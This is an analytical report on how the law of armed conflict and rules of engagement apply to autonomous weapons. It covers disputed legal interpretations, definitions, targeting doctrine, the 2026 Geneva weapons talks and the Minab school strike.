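# Applying the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement to autonomous weapons: interpretation, and disagreement between machine agents

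## The law, the rules of engagement and the weapons

The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law, limits how states and armed groups fight wars. Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's or alliance's orders on when, where and how its forces may use force. A commander planning an attack must decide whether LOAC and ROE both allow the target, the timing and the means. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. People must therefore make part of the decision before any target is in view, or leave it to the machine.

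### The law

Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and deals mainly with wars between states. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an incoming missile with a gun is therefore legally an attack, subject to the same rules as bombing from an aircraft.

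Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives. Article 48 states this duty in general form, and Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature, while a farmhouse meets it when soldiers are firing from the windows and may no longer meet it an hour after they leave.

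Proportionality limits attacks even on military objectives. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the test compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, it depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, not on how many people actually died. The treaty gives no figure or formula for weighing one against the other.

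The precautions in Article 57 are mostly duties of effort. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive. As Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the proportionality rule concerns only attacks on military objectives, so a commander cannot complete the proportionality assessment before verifying the target.

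Several militarily important states have never joined the Protocol, among them the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. They are bound instead by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, which need no signature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes LOAC, counts distinction, proportionality and precautions among these rules. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* cites treaty article and customary rule side by side. A state outside the treaty can still dispute how closely the two match, and Türkiye kept that option open in Geneva in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate was ready to join consensus on a text about autonomous weapons, but only on the understanding that its "must" clauses reflect obligations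 each state already has. The delegate added that Türkiye's acceptance did not amount to acknowledging those clauses as settled custom.

### Rules of engagement

ROE add policy and orders to the law. Governments and alliances issue them, often as a list of permissions and prohibitions for one operation. Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules but may not loosen them on their own authority. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member governments, approves the ROE for an operation. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues standing rules, and commanders supplement them for particular missions. Some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as binding commands. NATO restricts access to its manual, but anyone can read the *San Remo Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009), a model that several states have used to write their own. Soldiers often get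 a short version of their ROE on a printed card.

An attack can be lawful and still break the ROE. Suppose the enemy moves ammunition over a bridge at night, when no civilians are near. The bridge is very probably a military objective and the expected civilian harm is small, so LOAC permits the attack. But the attacker's government may want the bridge intact for its own advance or for the people who will live there after the war, or it may have promised an ally to leave it alone. So its ROE may forbid attacks on bridges or reserve the decision for a higher headquarters. A local commander who destroys the bridge anyway has disobeyed orders without violating LOAC. However, ROE cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, such as firing on an ambulance that is collecting the wounded.

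Clearing a target means judging that the law, the ROE and the orders in force all permit an attack on it. ROE can change overnight while the law and the target stay the same, and two allied ships sailing side by side may have different ROE. ROE also cover self-defence, usually by permitting force against a hostile act (an attack under way) or hostile intent (signs that an attack is imminent).

### Facts, interpretation, application

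Clearing a target takes three steps: finding the facts, interpreting the rule, and applying the rule to the facts. If a surveillance drone films a lorry at a farm behind the front, finding the facts means establishing what the lorry carries, who is driving, who else is at the farm, and how reliable the pictures are. Interpreting the rule means settling what its words cover. States disagree, for example, about whether an "effective contribution to military action" includes a load of oil that the enemy will sell to pay for the war. Applying the rule means deciding whether the lorry, given the facts the commander has, falls under the rule as the commander interprets it.

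Errors at different steps need different remedies. A better camera might show that the lorry carries oil, but it would not settle whether oil for export counts as a military objective. The steps also affect one another, since a commander has to find out where the oil is going under the wide reading but may not need to under the narrow one.

Sari finds a similar mixture in the duty of target verification, which he divides into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and determining which individual person or object the attack is aimed at. Gathering and assessing information are fact-finding, while legal characterisation involves both interpretation and application. Determining the individual target seems trivial when a pilot is looking at a single lorry, but it becomes a serious matter when a weapon is sent to search for lorries.

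### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense last revised its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action by an operator. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the directive's next sentence, which includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapon systems that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention" after a human has activated them.

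A third wording comes from Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 5 June 2026 its chair circulated a text describing a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening. The system combines weapons with "functionally integrated technological components". Unlike the American and ICRC wordings, the chair's text adds identification to selection and engagement, and it refers to a combination of parts rather than simply a weapon system. The essential point in all three is that the machine selects the target and applies force to it without human intervention.

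The group changed the June wording in the text it adopted by consensus on 4 September, which Sari sets out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The parts now need only be "operating together", the system need only be "capable of" the three functions, and the engagement must be one that "results in loss of life". The chair told delegates that a system's capability decides whether it fits the description, whatever its designers intended. Sari doubts the chair's assurance that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated". His doubt seems justified, because a distant radar that can feed data to a missile battery may operate together with it without being necessary to it. Lundgren and Wood also object that the new text is too broad. Debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so even a system that only shoots at missiles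 is capable of causing loss of life. The text is a working description, not law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding.

"Select" is the hardest word to interpret in all of these definitions, and Sari notes that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In practice, people write a target profile, which describes in advance the shape, heat, speed or radar signature of a kind of target, and the weapon strikes what matches it. According to the Geneva chair, the people planning an attack have determined the targets if they have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation. If they have only named a class of targets within which the system finds its own, the system is still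 autonomous. The US directive has a similar category, the "semi-autonomous" weapon, for systems meant to engage only the targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This category includes a missile fired at five tanks that an officer has seen, but not a munition sent into a valley to look for tanks.

An autonomous weapon finds its specific target only after activation, so it is unclear when the legal judgements must be made. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the user must make all of them beforehand, for every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period in which it is active. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the actual object struck, so the user cannot fully meet it at activation, when nobody has yet identified that object. On this view, some verification remains to be done after launch, which raises the question of how to divide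 it between operator and machine.

Definitions also determine which states can claim to have no autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood describe how the British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened that definition. The American definition is too broad, since read literally it covers landmines, although the Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive.

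Software that only advises people falls outside all of these definitions. Militaries use the term decision support for programs that sift intelligence, predict movements and recommend targets, while a person decides and a separate weapon carries out the strike. Sari distinguishes an autonomous weapon from this software because the weapon applies force itself. LOAC therefore treats it as a weapon, subject to the rules on weapons, and it is limited to the sensors and computing power it carries, which are far more limited than a headquarters'. The same recognition program could serve in either role, depending on whether a person makes a decision after its output and before the shot. A person who approves each recommendation in a few seconds may add little judgement, however. The September text blurs the boundary further, because a network component could count as part of a weapon merely because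 it may feed a targeting cycle.

### What is in service

Most autonomous weapons now in service defend ships, vehicles or bases against missiles, other projectiles and aircraft. The best-known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and more than twenty other states have adopted. During an engagement, it searches for targets, detects and tracks them, evaluates the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the German MANTIS are similar systems. According to the ICRC, militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out. The ICRC also reports that many of these weapons are fixed in place and that in almost all cases a human operator watches in real time and can intervene.

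These conditions simplify the legal work. An incoming anti-ship missile is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the gun fires, so people can do nearly all the interpreting in advance and leave the machine only a narrow question of fact to settle. Mines are a long-standing exception. Armed forces have used these crude autonomous weapons with far fewer limits, causing great harm to civilians.

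The use of autonomous weapons is now widening. The ICRC lists swarms, the rapid introduction of AI into targeting, and offensive systems such as loitering munitions like Israel's Harpy and HAROP, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. The ICRC has reason to stress this trend because it is campaigning for new treaty limits, but Sari, who disputes part of its legal position, also expects autonomous targeting of more kinds of objects in more kinds of places. A lorry or a farmhouse is much harder to classify than a missile, because its status depends on what people are doing with it.

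### Several agents in one system

In this report, an agent is a machine component that forms its own judgement from its own inputs. Engineers routinely use the term this way for software, without implying moral responsibility. Lundgren and Wood, who think that agency in the full sense does imply it, advise against using the term to define autonomous weapons at all.

One system may contain several agents because an engagement is a chain of tasks. CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, lists functions that the US military has automated: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, cueing them to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in its last seconds. Designers can give these tasks to separate components, on one platform or on many. Sari observes that in a networked force, which node detects a candidate target, which validates it and which fires may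 change with the circumstances. The number of sensors does not determine the number of agents. A system with a radar and a camera has one agent if both feed a single program that produces a single classification, and two agents if each sensor has its own program that reaches its own conclusion.

A battery that defends an airfield against drones might contain three agents. The radar agent detects a small object flying low towards the runway, finds that its speed and course match the profile of an attack drone, and approves firing. The camera agent detects the outline of a light aircraft with a cabin and does not approve. The records agent approves because it finds no flight plan for the object and places it inside the zone where the ROE permit fire at unidentified aircraft. None of the agents has malfunctioned, but they disagree, so the battery needs a combination rule, which turns their judgements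 into one decision. Under a majority vote, the battery fires at what may be a lost private pilot, while under a unanimity rule it holds fire and may let a drone carrying explosives reach the runway.

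## Why there is no settled method of interpretation

Two officers with the same pictures of the lorry at the farm may still disagree about whether they can attack it, because they read the rule differently. International law has a general method for reading treaties, which helps a lawyer work out what a word means but does not settle whether the officers can attack the lorry.

### How far the Vienna Convention goes

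Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out the method for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other international law that applies between the parties. Article 32 lets them consult the negotiating record, either to confirm a meaning or to find one when the text remains obscure or leads to an absurd result. When a treaty has authentic texts in several languages, Article 33 gives each text equal authority and requires interpreters to look for the meaning that best reconciles any differences.

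The word "feasible" limits the duty to verify a target. In ordinary English it means roughly "can be done". The French text of Additional Protocol I has *pratiquement possible*, which favours reading the word as "practicable" rather than merely "conceivable". During the negotiations some delegations wanted it to cover considerations of military success, which the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol criticised as too broad. When Britain ratified, it declared that it understood "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An interpreter who has consulted these sources has used most of what the three articles offer and has a respectable definition.

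Suppose a drone has watched a house for twenty minutes and its operators have seen two armed men go in. The drone has fuel for another half hour. More watching might show whether a family lives there, but the men may leave, and a convoy two valleys away has asked for the same drone. The officer in charge has to decide whether another half hour of watching is feasible. It is practically possible, and there are humanitarian and military considerations on both sides. The definition lists these factors but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

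"Excessive" is even harder to interpret. The treaty requires a comparison between civilian deaths and military advantage, which have no common unit, and in experiments even specialists given the same case have disagreed widely about what is excessive. Whether a target offers a "definite military advantage" depends on the period and area considered. W. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lieutenant colonel, explains in Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* (2026) that the advantage need not be immediate or nearby. An attacker may count gains that build up over a campaign, so long as the expectation is reasonable and not speculative. Destroying a bridge may therefore offer no definite advantage in tonight's firefight but a considerable one in next month's offensive, and the Vienna Convention doesn't specify which of the two an officer should consider.

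Another, more basic difficulty is that the Vienna rules are rules for reading treaties. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026), a primer on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, explains that none of the three states is a party to the Protocol, so its targeting provisions apply only as far as they reflect custom. Custom has no authentic text. Lawyers infer it from what states do and what states say the law requires, so a dispute about the scope of a customary rule becomes a dispute about evidence. In practice, lawyers argue over wording borrowed from the Protocol.

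### Civilians who join the fighting

The Protocol does not define what makes a civilian's part in hostilities "direct", or how long the resulting loss of protection lasts. In 2009, after several years of expert meetings that ended without agreement, the ICRC published an *Interpretive Guidance* as its own view. The guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step or as an integral part of a coordinated operation that does so. And the person must be acting in support of one side against the other. The ICRC has since illustrated this last condition with the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them for personal gain remains protected,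 while one who is taking them to the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts, even though a camera would record the same thing in both cases.

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* matches much of the guidance. Both treat a civilian who fires a weapon, spots targets or drives ammunition to an active firing position as a direct participant, and both leave a worker in a distant munitions factory protected. They differ on someone who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop. The ICRC holds that this only builds up the enemy's capacity, because someone still has to plant the bomb and set it off. The American test also includes whether the act contributes effectively and substantially to the enemy's ability to fight, and a bomb-maker's work can easily meet that standard.

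How long a civilian loses protection matters as much as which acts forfeit it. Under the ICRC's guidance, a farmer who lays mines four nights a week and ploughs during the day is a lawful target from the time he sets out to lay mines until he gets home, when he regains protection. Critics call this a revolving door. Under the American manual, someone with a pattern of taking part does not regain protection in the intervals. A commander who follows the manual could therefore bomb the farmer while he ploughs, but one who follows the guidance would have to wait until he next sets out or try to arrest him.

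Lawyers are similarly divided over organised armed groups. As Just Security notes, they widely accept that members of such groups can be targeted at any time, as soldiers can, but disagree about who counts as a member. The ICRC includes only people with a "continuous combat function", which leaves out the group's cook, bookkeeper and recruiters. The United States includes members generally. Its best argument is that an army's cook is a lawful target even while cooking, and it seems odd to treat an irregular force's cook better. The ICRC's best argument is that armies have uniforms and muster rolls, whereas an attacker usually has to infer membership of an armed group from someone's behaviour and company, and fighters also keep company with their families and grocers. I think the ICRC's argument is the stronger of the two when the attacker is watching from the air, but it rests on the risk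 of mistakes, so it has little force when a cook's membership is beyond doubt.

### The enemy's war economy

During the American Civil War, the Union destroyed cotton because the Confederacy was selling it abroad to buy arms. American military lawyers still cite this as a precedent, and their manual lists economic objects associated with "war-supporting or war-sustaining industries" among the things that belligerents have regarded as military objectives. Many states and commentators, including two contributors to Just Security's primer, require a closer link to military action than a contribution to the enemy's income.

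The late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein also interpreted military objectives broadly, but for a different reason. He argued that oil is so vital to modern warfare that refineries, pipelines and even crude oil fields are military objectives by their nature, whoever is using them. On the prevailing view, which Biggerstaff describes, such installations qualify only through their present or intended use.

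Every reading allows an attack on a depot that fuels an armoured brigade, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive and the attacker takes the required precautions. If the depot sells all its fuel abroad and the money goes into the state treasury, the prevailing view protects it, but Dinstein's view and the widest reading of "war-sustaining" expose it to attack. Money that goes straight to the armed forces is a harder case. Israel struck branches of al-Qard al-Hassan, a Lebanese financial institution, on the ground that Hezbollah was using funds there to buy weapons and pay its fighters, and Amnesty International called for an investigation into possible war crimes. Biggerstaff thinks that if the Israeli account is true, those holdings were plainly military objectives, much like an army's pay chest. It does not follow that an oil well becomes a military objective when its owner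 promises next year's earnings to the army, though the two cases are fairly close.

Biggerstaff also denies that the United States holds the wide view. He argues that American practice still requires a discernible causal connection to enemy military action, despite what the word "war-sustaining" suggests. His example is Kharg Island, through which about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports pass. American forces bombed mine and missile stores there and left the oil installations standing. But Washington may have spared the oil to protect the world economy, as he acknowledges, which weakens this evidence. The American strikes on the Islamic State's oil tankers and cash stores from 2015 onwards also fit the wide view better, although the group used some of its oil to fuel its own vehicles.

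### What to do in doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) is narrower and covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

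Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the rule. If any doubt were enough, Article 50(1) would protect almost everyone out of uniform, and many fighters. So Britain declared on ratifying that it would apply the article only where substantial doubt remained after the commander had assessed the available information, and that the article did not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The ICRC distinguishes the treaty's presumption from a more general requirement to assess whether there are sufficient indications to warrant an attack.

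Until 2023 the American manual rejected the presumption. It argued that customary law contained no such rule, that the rule might demand more certainty than war allows, and that it could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed this position. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced that the revised manual described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". She added that commanders may still decide quickly, on a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time. The department seems not to have revised the passage since. As of late November 2026, the newest entries in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* index included no later revision, though an index of articles cannot rule one out.

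The reversal drew criticism from the military side. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, from a centre at West Point, examined whether custom contains the presumption and questioned whether adopting it was prudent. A commentary in Lawfare made a point that seems to me more important, that the effect of the change depends on what it takes to overcome the presumption. Suppose an analyst is 60 percent sure that the men loading a van are fighters. A literal reading of Article 50(1) forbids the attack. The British reading probably does too, since most people would call a 40 percent chance of killing civilians a substantial doubt. Under the American wording, two officers could disagree in good faith about whether the information yet indicates that the men are fighters.

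The presumption also fails to protect civilians when outdated information leaves an attacker with no doubt about a target. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. The site had been a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard many years earlier, but Just Security describes the school as "undeniably civilian" when the missile struck. The treaty lists schools as an example of the objects the presumption covers. Yet an officer whose file still listed such a building as a Guard facility would have had no doubt that it was a military objective, unless someone checked the age of the file.

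### Why the disputes last

In domestic law, a court would sooner or later choose between readings like these. Very few courts have had the chance to do so for the law of armed conflict. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on direct participation in hostilities, in a case about targeted killings, but largely left the answer to be worked out case by case. The best-known attempt to set a numerical standard came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In 2011 its trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a legitimate target as evidence of unlawful shelling by the forces of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. The appeals judges found no adequate basis for the figure and acquitted him in 2012. The International Criminal Court might develop more case law, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran are not members.

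Even a trial may not clarify the rule. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* points out that the law almost always defines these war crimes by the attacker's conduct, not by the result. The number of dead is evidence of what the attacker expected, but it is seldom conclusive. An American tribunal at Nuremberg took the same approach in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to follow him. It judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him and acquitted him on that charge. This is fair to commanders, who cannot act on facts they learn later, but it means that the court decides whether one person's judgement was reasonable. Two opposite judgements can both be reasonable, and in that case an acquittal does not settle which one the next commander should make.

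Any such review comes after the event, often years later. Prompted by the Minab strike, Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. Part of the reason must be that the attackers hold the records of what they knew and expected.

Secrecy has a similar effect between wars. A state's working interpretation of the law is in its ROE, target lists and legal advice, most of which it classifies. Outsiders can see what the state attacks and what it spares, but not why. Restraint at Kharg Island, for example, could reflect legal duty or concern for the oil price, and outsiders could not tell which from the conduct alone. Interpreters therefore largely cannot rely on later practice, which Article 31 of the Vienna Convention treats as a guide to meaning.

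Governments also have reasons to leave their readings vague or unreconciled. LOAC binds both sides equally, so if a state adopts a wide reading of which targets are lawful, its enemies can rely on it too. For example, Iran struck oil refineries in Gulf states that host American forces. Biggerstaff doubts that Iran could lawfully attack the Aramco refinery or the Ruwais industrial complex, because he found no public sign that either was supporting military forces. But he notes that under Dinstein's wider reading, strikes on oil fields and refineries in the Gulf were arguably lawful. A state that adopts a narrow reading, however, gives up targets it may want to attack in the next war.

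Allies can leave differences in interpretation unresolved for a long time. Within NATO, Canada and the United States regard a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France regard it as surrender, according to research that the ICRC cites. In a joint operation, allies usually manage such differences by letting each country decline tasks that its own law or policy forbids. This keeps the coalition working but also removes most of the pressure to agree.

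### Open texture

Better drafting would remove some of these disputes but not all of them, because general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric car, and the dictionary will not help much.

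Hart traced this to two human limitations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also incomplete. The council that banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but it had not considered a child with an electric toy car, so it had not decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. An interpreter has no hidden intention to discover, and somebody has to choose. Hart added that rules of interpretation cannot remove this choice, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting. The same is true of the rules in the Vienna Convention. Both sides in the dispute about oil can appeal to the Protocol's "object and purpose", one stressing the protection of civilian life and the other the freedom to weaken an enemy's forces.

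"Excessive" and "feasible" are somewhat different from "vehicle", since their drafters knew they were leaving the decision to others. Hart also discussed this technique, in which lawmakers use a broad standard such as "due care" where cases vary too much to sort in advance, and let courts work out later what it requires. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the effort that rules and standards require in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it makes sense where similar cases come up often. With a standard, someone has to work out what it requires each time a case arises.

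Some LOAC rules are so precise that an engineer can test for compliance. A 1996 protocol on landmines, for example, requires that no more than one in ten of the anti-personnel mines a force scatters from a distance fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A good rule of this kind is much harder to imagine for proportionality. If the law forbade any attack expected to kill more than five civilians, it would protect a headquarters that was directing a massacre, and it would permit killing five civilians to attack one rifleman. Defenders would also know how many civilians they had to keep in a building to make an attack on it illegal.

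There is a good case for vagueness. A broad standard lets a commander respond to what is happening, gives the enemy less to exploit, and covers weapons nobody had thought of when the treaty was adopted in 1977. It also let governments with very different armies sign the same treaty.

The vague standard of "due care" works in civil law largely because courts apply it and explain their decisions. A driver who has hurt someone can be made to explain himself to a judge who has no stake in the result. The judge gives reasons, a higher court can correct them, and after some thousands of cases drivers and insurers know fairly well what due care means at a junction. A commander decides whether the expected civilian harm from his own attack is "excessive", perhaps in minutes, and in most cases nobody outside his own forces ever asks him why. He therefore has a judge's discretion without a judge's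 duty to give reasons. The difficulty grows when part of the judgement is built into software before the mission, because a classifier output such as "military vehicle, 0.87" contains no reasons that anyone could examine. Whether a machine may make legal assessments at all is a separate dispute.

I find the reply convincing as a criticism of how armed forces use standards, but much less so as an argument for replacing those standards with numbers. States can take a middle course by using their ROE to turn the standard into temporary rules for one operation, for instance by requiring a general's approval for any strike within 300 metres of a school. Such a rule is easy to follow and to change, but it reflects somebody's reading of the law, and few people can question that reading because ROE are usually secret.

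The ICRC proposes a firmer rule for autonomous weapons, arguing that users should direct them only at targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. In practice, this means objects that are military by nature, such as warships or military radars. The ICRC considers the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult or impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction. Its rule would bar autonomous attacks on the farmer with his mines and on most lorries and farmhouses. It would still require some interpretation, because Dinstein applied the phrase "by nature" to oil fields.

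### Geneva, November 2026

Governments could try to settle some of this in a new treaty. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. They gave their expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying its content or legal force. The previous mandate, quoted in a CCW (2025) meeting document, was only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, so the experts have moved on to drafting the instrument itself.

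In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority of delegations had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 earlier in the week. By about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no promise that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result non-committal, but his account of the concessions is detailed and fits the final text.

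Russia maintained that LOAC already governs these weapons, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The United States preferred voluntary norms, JURIST reports. Reuters, in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules and puts the number of supporters at around 100 countries. That figure is slightly too high if it is based on the campaigners' count. According to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, all 98 are supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a protocol.

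The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned before the conference that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said afterwards that the delay put civilians at risk. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse".

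The delegates also disagreed about the purpose of an instrument. According to Løvold, the instrument proposed in one draft would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". States that think existing law is sufficient would naturally go no further. Even clarifying the law would be difficult. To explain what distinction requires of a machine that searches for lorries, the experts would have to say which lorries are military objectives, and their governments disagree about that. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an interpretation it opposes.

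Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as willing governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also start without them.

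## Judging a target while the situation changes

Armed forces clear targets under existing rules, through a staff procedure that NATO calls the joint targeting cycle. Officers find a possible target, study it, check it against the law and the rules of engagement, approve it and attack it. This can take minutes or months, and the target may change in that time. If soldiers leave a farmhouse, or a building inside a barracks becomes a school, the judgement a lawyer signed can be wrong by the time the weapon arrives.

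### Planned and dynamic targeting

Sari describes NATO's doctrine of deliberate targeting, a six-phase process for targets that staff know about and have time to study. The North Atlantic Council first decides which sets of targets the alliance may consider. Staff then look for individual targets within those sets and compile a folder on each, recording where it is, what it looks like and what it does for the enemy. Legal advisers take part from this stage. A target with an adequate folder goes on a list of candidates.

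Candidate targets pass through two reviews. In quality control, analysts check whether the intelligence is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. In validation, reviewers decide whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the ROE. Staff also assess proportionality before they rank the validated targets for the joint force commander. The ranked list becomes an order when the commander approves it. Days or weeks may pass between validation and the attack.

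The crew that carries out the attack must still obtain positive identification. NATO defines this as recognising with reasonable certainty that a specific entity is a valid military objective, based on observing and analysing its characteristics. Crews may use their eyes, electronic sensors or transponders that distinguish friend from foe. Positive identification can be a weaker check than the definition suggests. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who points out that a single intelligence source is sometimes formally enough, even if it contains no information about the object's legal status. For example, a pilot who matches a building to the photograph in the target folder has confirmed that it is the right building, but not that soldiers still sleep there.

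Dynamic targeting is for targets that the staff found or selected too late for the deliberate process. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Operators detect something, establish its position and identity, and keep watching it. At the "target" step, the person with authority to approve the engagement considers the ROE and the expected civilian harm and decides. Legal questions that several offices handle in deliberate targeting are therefore handled in one step, often in one room, and according to American doctrine, staff may know less about such targets. Continuous tracking keeps the identification valid. If operators lose sight of a car in a tunnel and a similar car comes out, they have to identify it again. The Norwegian military manual includes this rule for attacks on people.

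### The four parts of verification

Sari divides target verification into four parts. Suppose a drone detects a long vehicle under some trees and the staff suspect it is a rocket launcher. They first have to gather information about the vehicle and the fighting around it, because whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances as well as the object itself. Then they have to assess how reliable the information is. The image may be a day old, two reports may come from the same informant, or the enemy may have put out a decoy. Danish guidance calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

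The staff then characterise the vehicle in law by deciding whether it meets the definition of a military objective and whether any other rule protects it. Finally, they must identify which individual object they mean, a step Sari calls individuation. He bases this step on the treaty's wording, which requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and on earlier drafts going back to 1958. Agreeing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the vehicle under these particular trees is a rocket launcher and not a timber lorry.

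The treaty requires only feasible efforts because negotiators in the 1970s rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. Britain and others thought that unrealistic. Sari thinks the required level of certainty should vary with the target's value and the harm a mistake would do, although the rule on doubt still applies when the information falls short.

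An attacker cannot verify a target once and rely on the result indefinitely. The British manual requires forces to keep reviewing their target lists, giving the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation using it moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a person or object on an approved list does not satisfy the duty to verify.

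### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school building had once belonged to the base, but the New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. They also showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, and states that at least one American missile hit the school.

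Explanations of how this happened rest mostly on anonymous sources. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times in March that the United States was responsible, and that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had received Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. A US official and a second person told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an error on the target list.

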